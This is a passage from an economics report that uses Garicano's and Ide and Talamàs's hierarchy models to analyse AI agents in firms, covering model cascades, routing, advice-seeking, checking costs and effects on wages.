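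The data on AI and layers also come mostly from before the spread of AI agents. Ewens and Giroud's résumés cover 2016 to 2023, and job postings are better at identifying companies that hired AI specialists than companies whose staff used a ready-made model. Even the firms that invested heavily in AI still had to hire and train people for nearly every position, so their learning costs were far from zero. The evidence can support a prediction about which way a firm will move when learning costs fall, but it covers too narrow a range of costs to show how far the firm will move.

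The net effect of a technology that lowers both costs is also uncertain. Bloom and colleagues expected no clear relationship between computers per employee and plant manager autonomy, because computers make it easier both to look things up and to ask someone else, and they found none. AI agents may have the same double effect. An agent with a capable model needs less help, but it can also send a question to a lead agent almost instantly.

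## What happens to the hierarchy when copying expertise costs nothing?

The evidence from firms doesn't cover learning costs near zero, but Garicano's formulas give a prediction for that limit. Discretion, the share of problems that workers solve alone, is 1 − 1/(hs), where h is the communication cost and the span of control s is λ/c − ln h. As the learning cost c approaches zero, the span grows without limit and discretion approaches 100%.

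### One training bill, many copies

Copying lowers c because all the copies share one training cost. Suppose that cost, spread over the time the model stays in use, is T per period for each unit of knowledge. If N copies are running, each copy's share is c = T/N. The table below sets T at 100 times what one worker can produce in a period and keeps λ = 1 and h = 0.2 from the earlier example.

| Copies (N) | Learning cost (c) | Discretion | Span of control | Solvers per 1,000 workers | Gain in net output from having solvers |
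|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 57% | 11.6 | 94 | 22% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 95% | 102 | 10 | 1.7% |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 99.5% | 1,002 | 1 | 0.16% |

With 1,000 copies, the organization has the same shape as the human one in the earlier example. With 100,000 copies, workers ask for help with one problem in 200, so one solver can serve a thousand of them. Solvers become a tiny share of the organization, but their total number stays between 86 and 100 because the number of workers grows about as fast as each worker's need for help shrinks.

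The gain from having solvers also disappears, because solvers mainly reduce how much workers need to learn. When c is small, a worker who can ask for help learns −(ln h)/λ less than one who can't. That is about 1.6 units of knowledge here, which saves each worker about 1.6c of output. The saving matters when c is 0.1 but is hardly noticeable when c is 0.001.

Even these figures overstate the need for solvers. They assume that each unit of knowledge costs T/N per solver, which is true only if all N copies carry the knowledge. If only 100 solvers carried it, each unit would cost T/100 per solver, which is a solver's entire output for the period. And once the developer has trained a model for the solvers, it can load the same weights onto the workers at no cost. The workers can then solve anything the solvers can, so they have no reason to ask them for help. Ide and Talamàs reach a matching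 result in their model, where a firm never puts the same AI in two layers. Any problem beyond the model's knowledge must go to a person or a different model, or stay unsolved.

### When asking gets cheaper too

AI can also lower the communication cost h, since a model reads a written question much faster than a person can listen to one. If c and h both approach zero, the outcome depends on their ratio.

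Consider the rarest problem that a worker still learns to solve. If workers have discretion D, the exponential distribution puts the frequency of that problem at λ(1 − D). Asking about it every time would cost roughly λ(1 − D)h, because each question takes up a share h of a solver's period and a period is worth about one unit of output. Learning the solution costs c. Workers keep learning until the two are equal, which gives

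D = 1 − c/(λh).

This limit is an algebraic result derived here from Garicano's formula, not an empirical finding. The table below compares several combinations using the exact formula with λ = 1.

| Learning cost (c) | Communication cost (h) | c/(λh) | Discretion | Span of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 57% | 11.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 52% | 104 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 50% | 1,006 |
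| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 95% | 1,004 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 99.5% | 1,002 |

In the top three rows, the costs of learning and asking both fall a hundredfold, but discretion barely changes. If the cost of learning falls faster, workers solve more of the problems themselves. If the cost of asking falls faster, they pass more problems up, and once λh drops to about the level of c, they learn nothing and pass on everything.

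The bottom three rows have almost identical spans, with about one solver per thousand workers. Yet in one of these organizations the workers solve nearly everything, while in another the solvers handle half of all problems. They can handle that many because each question takes only 0.002 of a period, so one solver can answer 500 questions in the time a worker takes to do one job. A very flat organization can therefore still solve many of its problems centrally.

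For copies of one model, the cost of learning, c, probably falls faster than the cost of communication, h. The developer lowers c each time it starts another useful copy, without inventing anything. Starting more copies doesn't lower h, because a solver still has to read every question and enough context to understand it. That points toward solving problems at the bottom of the hierarchy, at least when the workers lack expertise rather than a fact in another copy's context.

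### A floor under the cost of each link

Some of a manager's work may resist automation however good the technology gets. Farach, whose model has AI reducing the time a manager spends on each worker, examines this possibility in a September 2026 revision. The time per worker starts at b₀ and falls toward a floor b_min as the firm's stock of AI, K, grows:

b = b_min + (b₀ − b_min)/(1 + γK)

Here γ measures how effective the AI is, and a manager's span is at most 1/b. In Farach's numerical illustration, b₀ is 0.3 and γ is 1, so a manager without AI can handle about three workers. With no floor, the limit rises to 37 workers when K is 10 and 337 when K is 100. With a floor of 0.06, it rises only to 12 and 16 for the same values of K, and it can never pass 16.7. A firm with 1,000 workers would always need about 64 managers.

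The floor represents consequential decisions whose alternatives nobody can easily try out beforehand. In Farach's newsroom example, AI can draft the routine briefs, but an editor must still decide whether to run a contested story. As motivation, Farach cites a benchmark by Pan and colleagues that tests AI models on such choices in software and research projects. The models chose correctly 62.3% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, and 21.0% when it would emerge only after substantial further work.

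Farach assumes the floor rather than measuring it. The benchmark scores also improve when models get training or advice from earlier runs, so today's floor may not be permanent. Copying can lower the floor in some lines of work. A software team unsure between two designs can have copies build both and keep the one that works better, which Farach describes as turning judgment into computation. A newspaper can't test a decision to publish a story this way, because it can't undo publication.

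A floor has different effects in the two models. If Garicano's h stops falling while c continues toward zero, the ratio c/(λh) goes to zero and workers end up solving everything. In Farach's model, the floor keeps managers necessary. The difference is that Garicano's communication cost arises only when a worker asks a question, so workers who know enough never incur it. Farach's cost arises for every worker on the team, whatever that worker knows, because a manager has to make decisions for each worker even when expertise is free.

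### Running cost as the new learning cost

So far, this report has treated expertise as free once a developer has trained the model. But a more capable model usually needs more computing power to run, and users pay for that on every job. At the end of 2026, Anthropic charged $0.50 per million tokens of output from its small model Haiku 5.5 (for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens), $10 for Sonnet 5.5, $20 for Opus 5.5 and $40 for Fable 5.2. These prices include any profit margin, so they are only a rough guide to Anthropic's computing costs. But they are the running cost for a business that rents the models, and the most capable model costs 80 times as much as the cheapest.

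The extra price plays the same economic role as Garicano's c. An organization pays it for each copy in every period, even if most of the work doesn't need the extra ability. So it again makes sense to have less capable agents handle the common problems and pass the exceptions to a few capable ones. The hierarchy is made up of different models, since a copy still gains nothing by asking an identical copy for expertise. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page already suggests such a division, recommending Opus 5.5 as the starting point for most everyday coding and knowledge work and presenting Fable as the model for the hardest technical jobs.

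Engineers call the simplest version a cascade. A cheap model attempts every job, something checks the result, and an expensive model redoes the jobs that fail the check. Let p be the cost of running the cheap model on a job, P the cost of running the expensive one, k the cost of the check, and q the share of jobs that the cheap model solves. If the check is always right, the average cost per job is

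p + k + (1 − q)P.

Sending everything straight to the expensive model costs P. The cascade is cheaper when

qP > p + k.

The left side is what the cheap model saves on expensive work, and the right side is what the extra stage costs on every job. If P = 10, p = 1, k = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the cascade costs 1 + 0.5 + 4 = 5.5 per job instead of 10. With the same P, p and k, it would save money as long as the cheap model solved more than 15% of the jobs.

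With an 80-fold price difference and no checking cost, the cheap model would have to solve only 1 job in 80 for the cascade to break even. The cost of checking can therefore matter more than the cheap model's price. If checking an answer cost 6 in the example, perhaps because the expensive model had to read it closely, the cascade would cost 11 and lose money.

### When failure looks like success

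In Garicano's model, workers know when they have failed, but a language model often gives a plausible wrong answer to a problem it can't solve. The cascade therefore depends on a check that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The table below continues the example, assuming the expensive model always succeeds.

| What the check does | Cost per job | Wrong answers delivered per 100 jobs |
|---|---|---|
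| Makes no mistakes | 5.5 | 0 |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers | 3.5 | 20 |
| Rejects half of the right answers | 8.5 | 0 |

An overcautious check wastes money, which the operator will see on the bill. A lax check is more dangerous because it makes the system look cheaper, so someone who tracked only spending would prefer the cascade that gets one job in five wrong.

Some checks are this bad in practice. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) reports tests on small open models in which one checker rated its confidence in each answer. Of the answers it rated at 90 or more, 80.56% were wrong. Another checker, which used a fixed rule to compare answers with the source document, accepted only about a quarter of the cheap model's answers, but all of those were right. The cascade built on a source check scored 76.95%, against 67.19%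 for the best single model, and cost 12% more.

Whether a cascade is worthwhile also depends on how much a mistake costs. In the example with the lax check, the cascade saves 6.5 per job but gets 20% of jobs wrong, so it is worthwhile only if a mistake costs less than 6.5/0.2 = 32.5, slightly more than the cost of three runs of the expensive model.

Zellinger and Thomson (2025) made this comparison in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, using real models on difficult mathematics questions. They found that a large model alone typically beat a cascade once a mistake cost as little as $0.10. Mistakes in most business tasks cost more than that. Zellinger and Thomson suggest that an error in a hospital's medical notes probably costs more than $100, and an error in an online shop's search results perhaps $1.

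One of Zellinger and Thomson's cascades, which used Llama 3.1 405B as its first model, was an exception. It beat the large model alone even when a mistake cost as much as $10,000. Llama was fairly weak by itself, but its confidence was a good guide to whether its answers were right. In the bottom layer of a hierarchy, recognizing the limits of one's ability can matter more than having greater ability. They used models from 2025 or earlier, so the dollar figures have probably changed, but the reasoning about the price of a mistake still applies.

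### How much cascades save

The idea became prominent with FrugalGPT, a system that Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou presented in 2023. It trained a small model to score each answer and tried a more expensive model when the score was too low. According to Elbakoury and colleagues, its creators reported that it cut costs by up to 98% without losing accuracy compared with the best single model. On one benchmark, it matched GPT-4 at a fifth of the cost.

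Elbakoury and colleagues tested a cascade on 1,319 grade-school math problems, with GPT-6 Luna answering first and GPT-6.1 Sol as the fallback. A separate run of Luna rated confidence in each answer. The cascade got 97.95% right, compared with 97.88% for Sol alone, and cost 2.19 times less, or 2.70 times less if the cost of the confidence checks is excluded. Both savings are smaller than the tenfold saving in the paper's title, which comes from a worked example that assumes the cheapest model can handle 90% of queries.

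The questions that reached Sol were harder than average, as in any hierarchy that passes exceptions up. Sol answered 94.12% of them correctly, compared with 97.88% of the whole set. Predicting the cascade's accuracy from Sol's overall score would have given 98.92%, about one percentage point too high.

Hard questions also tend to need longer answers, which reduces the savings. Elbakoury and colleagues calculate that if the expensive model costs 25 times as much per token as the cheap one and handles 2% of requests, the bill falls almost 17-fold when all requests are equally long. If that 2% uses a hundred times as many tokens per request as the rest, the bill falls less than 1.5-fold, because those requests make up about two-thirds of the original bill and still go to the expensive model.

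### Choosing a model in advance

A router avoids paying for failed attempts by choosing a model before any work begins. In Garicano's terms, it tries to label each problem by difficulty so that hard ones can skip a layer. This works only if the router can identify which individual questions are hard.

Elbakoury and colleagues show how much depends on a router's ability to tell questions apart. Suppose the cheap model is right 90% of the time, the expensive one is right 99% of the time, and the user wants 98%. A router that can't distinguish between questions can still correctly predict a 90% success rate for the cheap model. But it can reach the target only by sending a random share φ of questions to the expensive model, where 0.90 + 0.09φ = 0.98, so φ is about 89%. Even if the expensive model costs 25 times as much, the router would cut the bill by only about a tenth.

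Real routers sometimes do no better than choosing between models at random. On 2,500 new math questions, a router that Elbakoury and colleagues trained scored 96.28%, while a random mix of the two models with the same total cost scored 96.32%. In another test, none of their candidate routers met the quality standard they set, so the system used its best model for everything. These are small tests by one team, but they fit Garicano's assumption that it's hard to know how difficult a problem is before trying it.

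### Why two layers are usually enough

Garicano's exponential model sets no limit on the number of layers. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) tested how many layers a cascade of AI models needs, choosing the best combinations from eight models on five benchmarks. Bouchard tried nine ways of scoring confidence and compared systems with equal budgets.

Moving from one model to two raised average accuracy by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and in the other 17 the largest gain was 0.43 points.

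This seems to be because many of the same questions are hard for all the models. Bouchard simulated confidence scores that separated right answers from wrong ones very well. When a score reflected only whether the current model had answered correctly, adding a third model helped on four of the five benchmarks. The gain disappeared when the score also reflected difficulty that all the models shared, because the cascade then sent many questions to later models that also got them wrong. In Garicano's model, workers in the next layer know exactly what those in the previous one don't, whereas a larger AI model often has more of the same knowledge and has trouble with the same questions.

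This overlap lets a small model decline a question outright when even the large one would probably fail. In *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025), this cut costs by 13.0% and the error rate by 5.0% on average, while the system declined 4.1% more often. The bottom layer should therefore be able to answer, pass the problem up, or report that nobody in the organization is likely to solve it.

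Bouchard's result is an average, and a third model can still be worth including when prices are far apart. Elbakoury and colleagues give an example with models that cost 1, 2 and 100 per request. The cheapest handles only 10% of requests, too few to justify its cost if the middle model would otherwise handle them. But the middle model's checker rejects that model's correct answers to those same requests. Without the cheapest model, they would all go to the one that costs 100, and the average cost would rise from 12.8 to 22. The condition qP > p + k is therefore reliable for a pair of models but can give the wrong answer for a longer chain.

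### Asking for advice

In a cascade, the large, expensive model restarts the job from the beginning, unlike Garicano's solver, who helps a worker in less time than the job would take. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) points out that every escalation needs a full run of the large model, so the savings shrink when the small model often fails. It proposes buying a hint from the large model instead and letting the small one finish.

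In the running example, suppose a hint costs 2, a fifth of the cost of a full run, and the cheap model then tries again at a cost of 1. If the hint always works, the average cost per job is 1 + 0.5 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.7, about half the cascade's 5.5.

Developers have begun to sell this arrangement as a product. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a version in which a cheaper model does the whole task and can consult the more capable Opus when it gets stuck. Opus reads the shared context and writes a short plan, typically 400 to 700 tokens, but never uses tools or addresses the user. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Haiku's score rose from 19.7% to 41.2% with Opus as an adviser. The pair scored 29% lower than the mid-priced Sonnet working alone, but cost 85% less per task.

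Anthropic reported that Sonnet scored 2.7 percentage points higher on a set of programming tasks and cost 11.9% less with Opus as an adviser than it did alone. An adviser could save money by stopping a model from pursuing a bad plan. However, Sonnet used extended reasoning only when it worked alone, so some of the saving may have come from turning that setting off.

*Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) measures the cost of taking advice. Its adviser learns from an agent's past failures and writes guidance for each new task. On a set of finance tasks, the advised agent cost 23% more per query than the same agent without advice, partly because it had to read the guidance on every call and do the extra work the guidance recommended. It still cost 37% less than the agent's high-effort setting and scored higher. The communication cost therefore falls on both the worker and the solver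 in this case, whereas Garicano's model assigns all of it to the solver.

### Knowing when to ask

An adviser is useful only if the worker asks at the right moment. Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ask Your Advisor*, using a cheap Gemini model as the worker and a stronger model as the adviser. On 50 software repair tasks, the cheap model succeeded 18% of the time at a total cost of $11.48, while the stronger model succeeded 62% of the time at $45.90.

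When the system could decide whether to ask for advice, it rarely did, averaging 0.41 requests per software task, and 77% of those requests came in the last third of the work. Success rose only to 29.3%. Asking at random, about two and a half times per task, did no better, at 28.0%.

Sowietzki and colleagues then trained a separate controller to decide when the cheap model should ask for advice. The controller learned from practice tasks when advice tended to be worthwhile, based on how far the work had progressed, whether an error had appeared and whether the adviser had already helped. With this controller, the cheap model succeeded on 48.0% of the software tasks for $22.09. Across three kinds of work, the controller closed between 44% and 81% of the performance gap between the two models, for less than half of the strong model's cost.

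During training, the controller is penalized for each question, which closely parallels Garicano's communication cost. When Sowietzki and colleagues raised this penalty from 0.10 to 0.50, questions fell from 2.78 to 1.55 per task, as Garicano's model predicts. The success rate also fell, from 48.0% to 29.3%. Garicano's workers would have responded by learning more, but the workers in this experiment had fixed weights and could only go without help.

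Several older methods did badly on these long tasks, where failed attempts and restarts are both expensive. FrugalGPT solved 31.3% of the software tasks for $22.61, about what a random mix of the two models would achieve for the same money. AutoMix, a cascade in which the small model checks its own answers, cost more than the strong model alone on two of the three benchmarks and succeeded less often.

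Workers often didn't act on advice, even when it was well timed. This was the main problem in 58% of the software tasks that still failed with the controller, where the worker had received relevant advice but not used it. Workers rarely ignored advice on customer service tasks. Garicano's model assumes that workers always use the answers they get, so it leaves out a problem that can decide whether a hierarchy of AI models works at all.

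### If running costs keep falling

A hierarchy of models can still be worthwhile when computing gets cheaper. If p, P and k all fall tenfold, the condition qP > p + k is unchanged, because it depends only on relative prices. But the cost of running a model falls relative to the cost of a mistake. In the example with the lax check, the cascade was worthwhile only if a mistake cost less than 32.5. After a tenfold fall in prices, that limit would be 3.25, and many more businesses would do better to send everything to the strong model.

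Prices for a given level of ability have been falling, and new top models have been getting cheaper too. Fable 5.2 launched at $40 per million output tokens, while its predecessor cost $50. But developers can release more capable models that cost more to run, and these create a new top layer for the problems that today's best models can't solve. A hierarchy of models is therefore most likely to last where the newest model costs far more than an adequate one, and where mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch.

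## What happens when identical AI agents join organizations of people?

Many organizations will use AI agents alongside people, who differ in what they know and can't be copied. Ide and Talamàs published the main formal model of these mixed organizations in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025. They start with a version of Garicano's hierarchy in which some people know more than others, then add AI agents that all know the same amount.

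This model has no learning cost because each person's knowledge is fixed. Any firm can apply the AI's knowledge using as much computing power ("compute") as it rents. In the economy, AI has the same effect as adding a very large workforce whose members all have the same ability.

### How the model works

As in Garicano's model, each job comes with one problem, and solving it yields one unit of output. But here a problem's difficulty is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A person with knowledge z can solve any problem easier than z, so z is also the share of problems they can solve alone.

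Firms have at most two layers, and each request for help again takes up a share h of a solver's period. Workers with knowledge z ask about a share 1 − z of their jobs, so one solver has time for

n(z) = 1/[h(1 − z)]

workers. Rearranging gives z = 1 − 1/(hn), which is the formula for discretion in Garicano's model.

Every AI agent uses one unit of compute and has the same knowledge, z_AI, which is below 1. Ide and Talamàs assume that there are more AI agents than people have time to work with, and always more jobs waiting. The surplus agents therefore work alone and produce z_AI each on average. The rent for a unit of compute must equal z_AI, because at any lower rent firms could profit by running more agents and would bid the rent up.

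### Five kinds of firm

With people and AI agents available for both layers, the model allows five kinds of firm:

- one person working alone
- one AI agent working alone
- a human solver with human workers
- a human solver with AI workers
- an AI solver with human workers

No firm puts AI agents in both layers. Suppose z_AI is 0.9. Twenty agents working alone solve 18 out of 20 problems on average, and the other two are too hard for an AI solver as well. Adding an AI solver would leave output at 18 and cost another 0.9 in rent. Easier communication wouldn't change this.

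Workers' discretion depends heavily on which layer the AI occupies. If h is 0.5 and the workers are AI agents with knowledge of 0.9, they solve 90% of problems without asking, and one person can support 20 of them. If the same AI is the solver for people who know nothing, the workers solve no problems alone, and each agent can support only two of them. So the same AI can make problem solving more or less centralized.

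### When supervising AI pays

With h again at 0.5 and z_AI at 0.9, a person with knowledge of 0.95 who supervises 20 AI workers raises the share of solved problems to 95%, for an output of 19. The rent for the AI workers is 18, so the supervisor earns 1.0, compared with 0.95 for working alone. Someone with knowledge of 0.94 would earn only 0.8 by supervising the same team, less than the 0.94 they would earn alone. A supervisor therefore has to know noticeably more than the AI to earn more than they would by working alone.

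The person at 0.95 may do even better by supporting people instead of AI agents. If people's knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the model's equilibrium conditions imply that this person does best with about seven workers who can each solve 73% of problems. These workers need more help than AI agents, but they cost about 0.79 each instead of 0.9, and the person supporting them earns 1.15.

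In this equilibrium, only people with knowledge above about 0.97 supervise AI workers, while AI solvers help people with knowledge below about 0.48. Almost half the population works in firms that use no AI. AI isn't free to firms even when compute is abundant, because each agent a firm hires could produce 0.9 on its own.

Someone who can solve every problem earns 20 × (1 − 0.9) = 2.0 by supervising AI. These earnings are the same for any z_AI below 1, because with a better AI the supervisor adds less to each agent's work but can support proportionally more agents. The earnings end abruptly when z_AI reaches 1, because the supervisor has nothing left to add. Ide and Talamàs show that even the most knowledgeable people then lose from the arrival of AI.

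### Basic and advanced AI

Before AI arrives, everyone below a certain level of knowledge is a worker and everyone above it is a solver. If knowledge is spread evenly and h is 0.5, that level is 0.76. Ide and Talamàs call an AI "basic" if it has the knowledge of a pre-AI worker and "advanced" if it has the knowledge of a pre-AI solver.

A firm's size here means its output, and its productivity means output per unit of time or compute spent on production. This productivity equals the solver's knowledge. Decentralization means the span of control, which is the number of workers, human or AI, that a solver supports. A solver can support a bigger team only if its members solve more problems alone, so workers in a more decentralized firm have more discretion.

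The table compares a basic AI and an advanced one, using the values from the paper's own numerical example.

| | No AI | Basic AI (0.425) | Advanced AI (0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who are workers | 76% | 43% | 85% |
| People who are solvers | 24% | 47% | 15% |
| Two-layer firms per 100 million people | 23.6 million | 46.7 million | 29.3 million |
| Widest span of control | 8.5 | 3.5 | 13.3 |
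| Lowest productivity of a two-layer firm | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Output of the smallest two-layer firm | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Output of the largest two-layer firm | 8.5 | 3.5 | 13.3 |

Basic AI adds a large supply of cheap workers, which increases the demand for solvers. The most knowledgeable human workers therefore become solvers. They used to work in the largest teams, because they needed the least help. The people who remain workers now get help from less knowledgeable solvers than before, so they become less productive.

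The most knowledgeable people earn more with basic AI, even though their teams shrink. Before AI, a person who could solve every problem supported 8.5 workers, who cost about 0.81 each, and earned 1.58. With basic AI, the same person supports only 3.5 agents but earns 2.0, because each agent costs 0.425. That leaves the solver 0.575 per agent, compared with about 0.19 per worker before.

Advanced AI does the opposite by competing with the weakest solvers, who become workers. These former solvers need less help than any previous worker did, so whoever supports them can have a bigger team. When z_AI is close enough to 1, the largest firms each consist of one person and many AI workers.

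The January 2025 version of the paper describes these results as firms becoming larger or smaller, but its proofs concern extremes, such as the widest span and the least productive firm, and don't establish what happens to the average firm. A later version moves the subject to an appendix and focuses on workers and their pay.

The same AI model can also be basic in one economy and advanced in another. If h were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the dividing line between workers and solvers would rise from 0.76 to 0.90. An AI at 0.85 would then count as basic and would reduce the widest span instead of increasing it. Ide and Talamàs suggest that one AI system could push people toward problem solving in rich countries and toward routine work in poorer ones, where communication is worse or people have less knowledge.

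### AI that can only give advice

So far, AI agents in the model could do any job that a person with the same knowledge could do. Ide and Talamàs call this autonomous AI and compare it with AI that can only advise, because of either technical limits or regulation.

An advice-only agent that isn't helping anyone produces nothing. Compute is abundant, so some of it sits idle and its rent falls to zero. The table shows what people would earn with h at 0.5, z_AI at 0.9 and human knowledge spread evenly.

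| Person's knowledge | No AI | Advice-only AI | Autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 1.14 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.17 | 2.00 |
| Average | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.72 |

A person who knows nothing can solve 90% of problems with the AI's advice, and keeps the full 0.90 when that advice is free. An autonomous AI gives the same advice but costs 0.9 per period, because it could be doing jobs itself. Two workers split that cost, so each keeps 0.45.

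These figures illustrate two general results. The least knowledgeable people never do worse with advice-only AI than with autonomous AI or no AI, and they do better once the AI knows enough for anyone to use it. Highly knowledgeable people do better with autonomous AI than with advice-only AI, because autonomous AI can do routine work for them.

Autonomous AI hurts people whose knowledge is close to its own. In this example, it hurts the fifth of the population with knowledge between about 0.77 and 0.97, some of whom know more than the AI. The least knowledgeable people gain only if the AI knows enough. When h is 0.5, z_AI must be above about 0.71, so the basic AI, at 0.425, would make them worse off.

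Wages don't include what the owners of compute earn. With 2.25 AI agents per person, enough to meet the assumption of abundant compute in this example, autonomous agents would earn their owners about 2.0 per person. Total output would be 2.7 per person, three times as much as with advice-only AI. Limiting AI to giving advice would therefore raise most people's wages in this example but cut output by about two-thirds. Whether most people would be better off with autonomous AI depends on who owns the compute or how a government taxes it, and the model includes neither.

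Ide and Talamàs use this contrast to explain why studies of AI at work seem to disagree. They cite a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond in which an AI assistant that only gave advice greatly helped less skilled customer support staff but made little difference to experienced ones. They also cite Berger and colleagues, who found that after ChatGPT appeared, job postings fell for low-knowledge office work but rose for executives and other high-knowledge roles. Those employers may have expected AI to do the routine work itself.

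The explanation fits, but the evidence on job postings supports it only weakly, since many other things affected hiring after 2022. A more secure practical lesson from the customer support study is that an AI adviser helping beginners doesn't show that an AI agent able to do their jobs would help them too.

### Fixed time per question

The model uses the same helping time, h, whether a person helps a person, a person helps an AI agent or an AI agent helps a person. In practice, these times probably differ. An agent may have produced hundreds of pages of work before it gets stuck, and a person has to understand enough of it to help.

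Someone who knows only a little more than the AI gains from supervising it only if its questions are quick to answer. The person at 0.95 earned 1.0 with a team of 20 AI workers when each question took half a period. If each question took 0.53 of a period, the team would shrink to just under 19 and the person would earn slightly more by working alone.

### Knowledge on a single scale

In the model, anyone who knows more than someone else also knows everything that person knows. This is why no human solver ever knows less than the AI. Real AI systems have uneven abilities and can fail at tasks a fairly ordinary employee finds easy.

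Suppose a person can solve only 60% of problems overall, but can solve half of those that an AI with knowledge of 0.9 can't. Twenty agents bring this person two problems per period, and the person solves one of them. Output is 19 and rent is 18, so the person earns 1.0, the same as the person at 0.95 did. A supervisor's usefulness depends on how many of the AI's failures they can fix, which the model can't represent separately from how much they know.

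Uneven ability wouldn't be a reason to use AI in both layers, however, because copies of one model have the same gaps. The result does assume that an agent's knowledge determines whether it can solve a problem. If a second attempt sometimes succeeds where the first failed, another copy could be useful without knowing anything new.

Ide and Talamàs find that a weaker AI model can stay in use alongside the best one only if it needs much less compute.

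### Only two layers

In a two-layer firm, a worker can pass a problem up only once, so people who know slightly less than the AI may ask a human solver even though the AI's advice is free. With advice-only AI at 0.9, a person at 0.85 asks a human because the AI could solve only a third of the problems that this person can't.

Real firms can let staff ask the AI first and then a person. Ide and Talamàs note that if firms could have any number of layers and asking took none of the worker's time, everyone who knew less than the AI would consult it and so, in effect, have its knowledge. Human solvers would then see only the problems that the AI couldn't solve. That could make the most knowledgeable people more valuable, but they would still prefer autonomous AI, and the least knowledgeable would still prefer AI that only gives advice.

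### An endless supply of jobs

The rent is 0.9 only if there is always another job for an AI agent to do. If customers wanted only a limited number of repairs or contracts, extra agents would have nothing to produce and the rent would fall.

In an extension of the model where compute exceeds the available jobs, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. A hierarchy remains, because the most knowledgeable people handle the problems that the AI can't solve. This outcome is much harsher than in the main model, where everyone has work and total wages rise. The difference comes from changing an assumption about demand while keeping the AI's ability the same.

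### Mistakes that nobody notices

AI agents often fail without detecting it, so a careful supervisor also has to check work that looks finished. The model leaves out this checking. Suppose the person at 0.95 spends a twentieth of a period checking each agent's work, on top of answering its questions. Each agent then takes up a tenth of the supervisor's time instead of a twentieth, so the team shrinks from 20 agents to 10. The person earns 0.5 and would do much better working alone.

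*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) focuses on such errors and starts from a firm with two layers. Its AI is a tool that each worker uses, not an agent with its own position, and firms also choose how much their workers should know. Adopting the tool is worthwhile only if it gives false answers rarely enough. As the tool improves, firms hire less knowledgeable workers, and each manager may supervise fewer people.

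The earlier example shows how that can happen. In that firm, workers solve 80% of problems, each call takes 0.4 of a period, and the span is 12.5. If the firm kept the same workers, a reliable AI tool that solves half of the problems they can't solve would double the span to 25. But the firm may replace them with cheaper workers who can solve only 50% of problems alone. With the tool, these workers solve 75%, so they ask for help with about a quarter of their jobs, and the span falls to 10.

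Ide and Talamàs's model fixes what each person knows, so people in it can't respond to AI by learning more or less. If AI changes how much people learn, or whether firms still train beginners, its long-run effect on spans could differ from what the model predicts. Learning on the job is a particular worry. Ide and Talamàs cite a 2022 survey in which many merger lawyers feared that AI tools for tasks such as document review were taking away the work that junior lawyers learn from. A firm that gives all its routine work to AI may later struggle to replace the people who can solve the problems AI can't.

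## Why would agents with the same expertise still form a hierarchy?

Identical copies don't need the layers in Garicano's model, which exist because solvers know things that workers don't. But economists have also explained hierarchies without assuming that some members know more than others. One explanation is that an organization may receive more information than one member can read in time. Another is that every member makes mistakes that a second look might catch. Both explanations apply to AI agents, although copying weakens the second much more.

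### Combining many reports quickly

In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, Radner (1993) treated managers as information processors with limited capacity. He judged an organization by how many processors it needs and how long it takes to turn incoming information into a decision.

The basic job is to combine a batch of items into one result, such as a total or the best of many bids. The way the items are grouped must not affect the result, just as (2 + 3) + 4 equals 2 + (3 + 4). An agent needs one step to read an item, or another agent's partial result, and combine it with its running result.

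One agent working alone takes 40 steps to combine 40 items, but eight agents can do it in eight steps. Each agent reads five items in the first five steps, which leaves eight subtotals. In the sixth step, four of the agents each read a colleague's subtotal and combine it with their own, which leaves four subtotals. The seventh step leaves two, and the eighth produces the answer.

With N items and P agents (and at least as many items as agents), the shortest possible time is

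⌊N/P⌋ + ⌈log₂(P + N mod P)⌉,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and N mod P is the remainder when P divides N. The first term is the time that all the agents spend reading items. They then have P subtotals and perhaps a few unread items. Each further step can at most halve the number of pieces, because an agent has to join two pieces to get rid of one.

| Agents | Steps for 40 items | Items and subtotals read in total |
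|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 21 | 41 |
| 4 | 12 | 43 |
| 8 | 8 | 47 |
| 12 | 7 | 51 |
| 40 | 7 | 79 |

Eight agents together do 18% more reading than one and finish in a fifth of the time. Adding agents beyond twelve increases the reading without saving time.

The agent that ends up with the answer needs no special ability. It reads five items like everyone else, then reads three colleagues' subtotals, which cover the work of one, two and four agents respectively. With these layers, the job takes eight steps. If all seven colleagues reported to it directly, it would read seven subtotals and the job would take 12 steps.

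Copies need this kind of hierarchy only to finish a single task sooner, since they can handle a faster flow of tasks by working separately. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* describes both as benefits of extra managers in this line of research. Suppose a new batch of 40 items arrives every ten steps. Four agents can keep up by taking turns, each handling a whole batch alone, but every answer then takes 40 steps.

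Another reason for AI agents to divide up their reading is that a copy's context fills up as it reads, whereas Radner's processors keep only a running result. Forty reports of 50,000 tokens each total two million tokens, which wouldn't fit in a one-million-token context. A single copy could summarize a few reports at a time and clear its context in between, but that would be slow.

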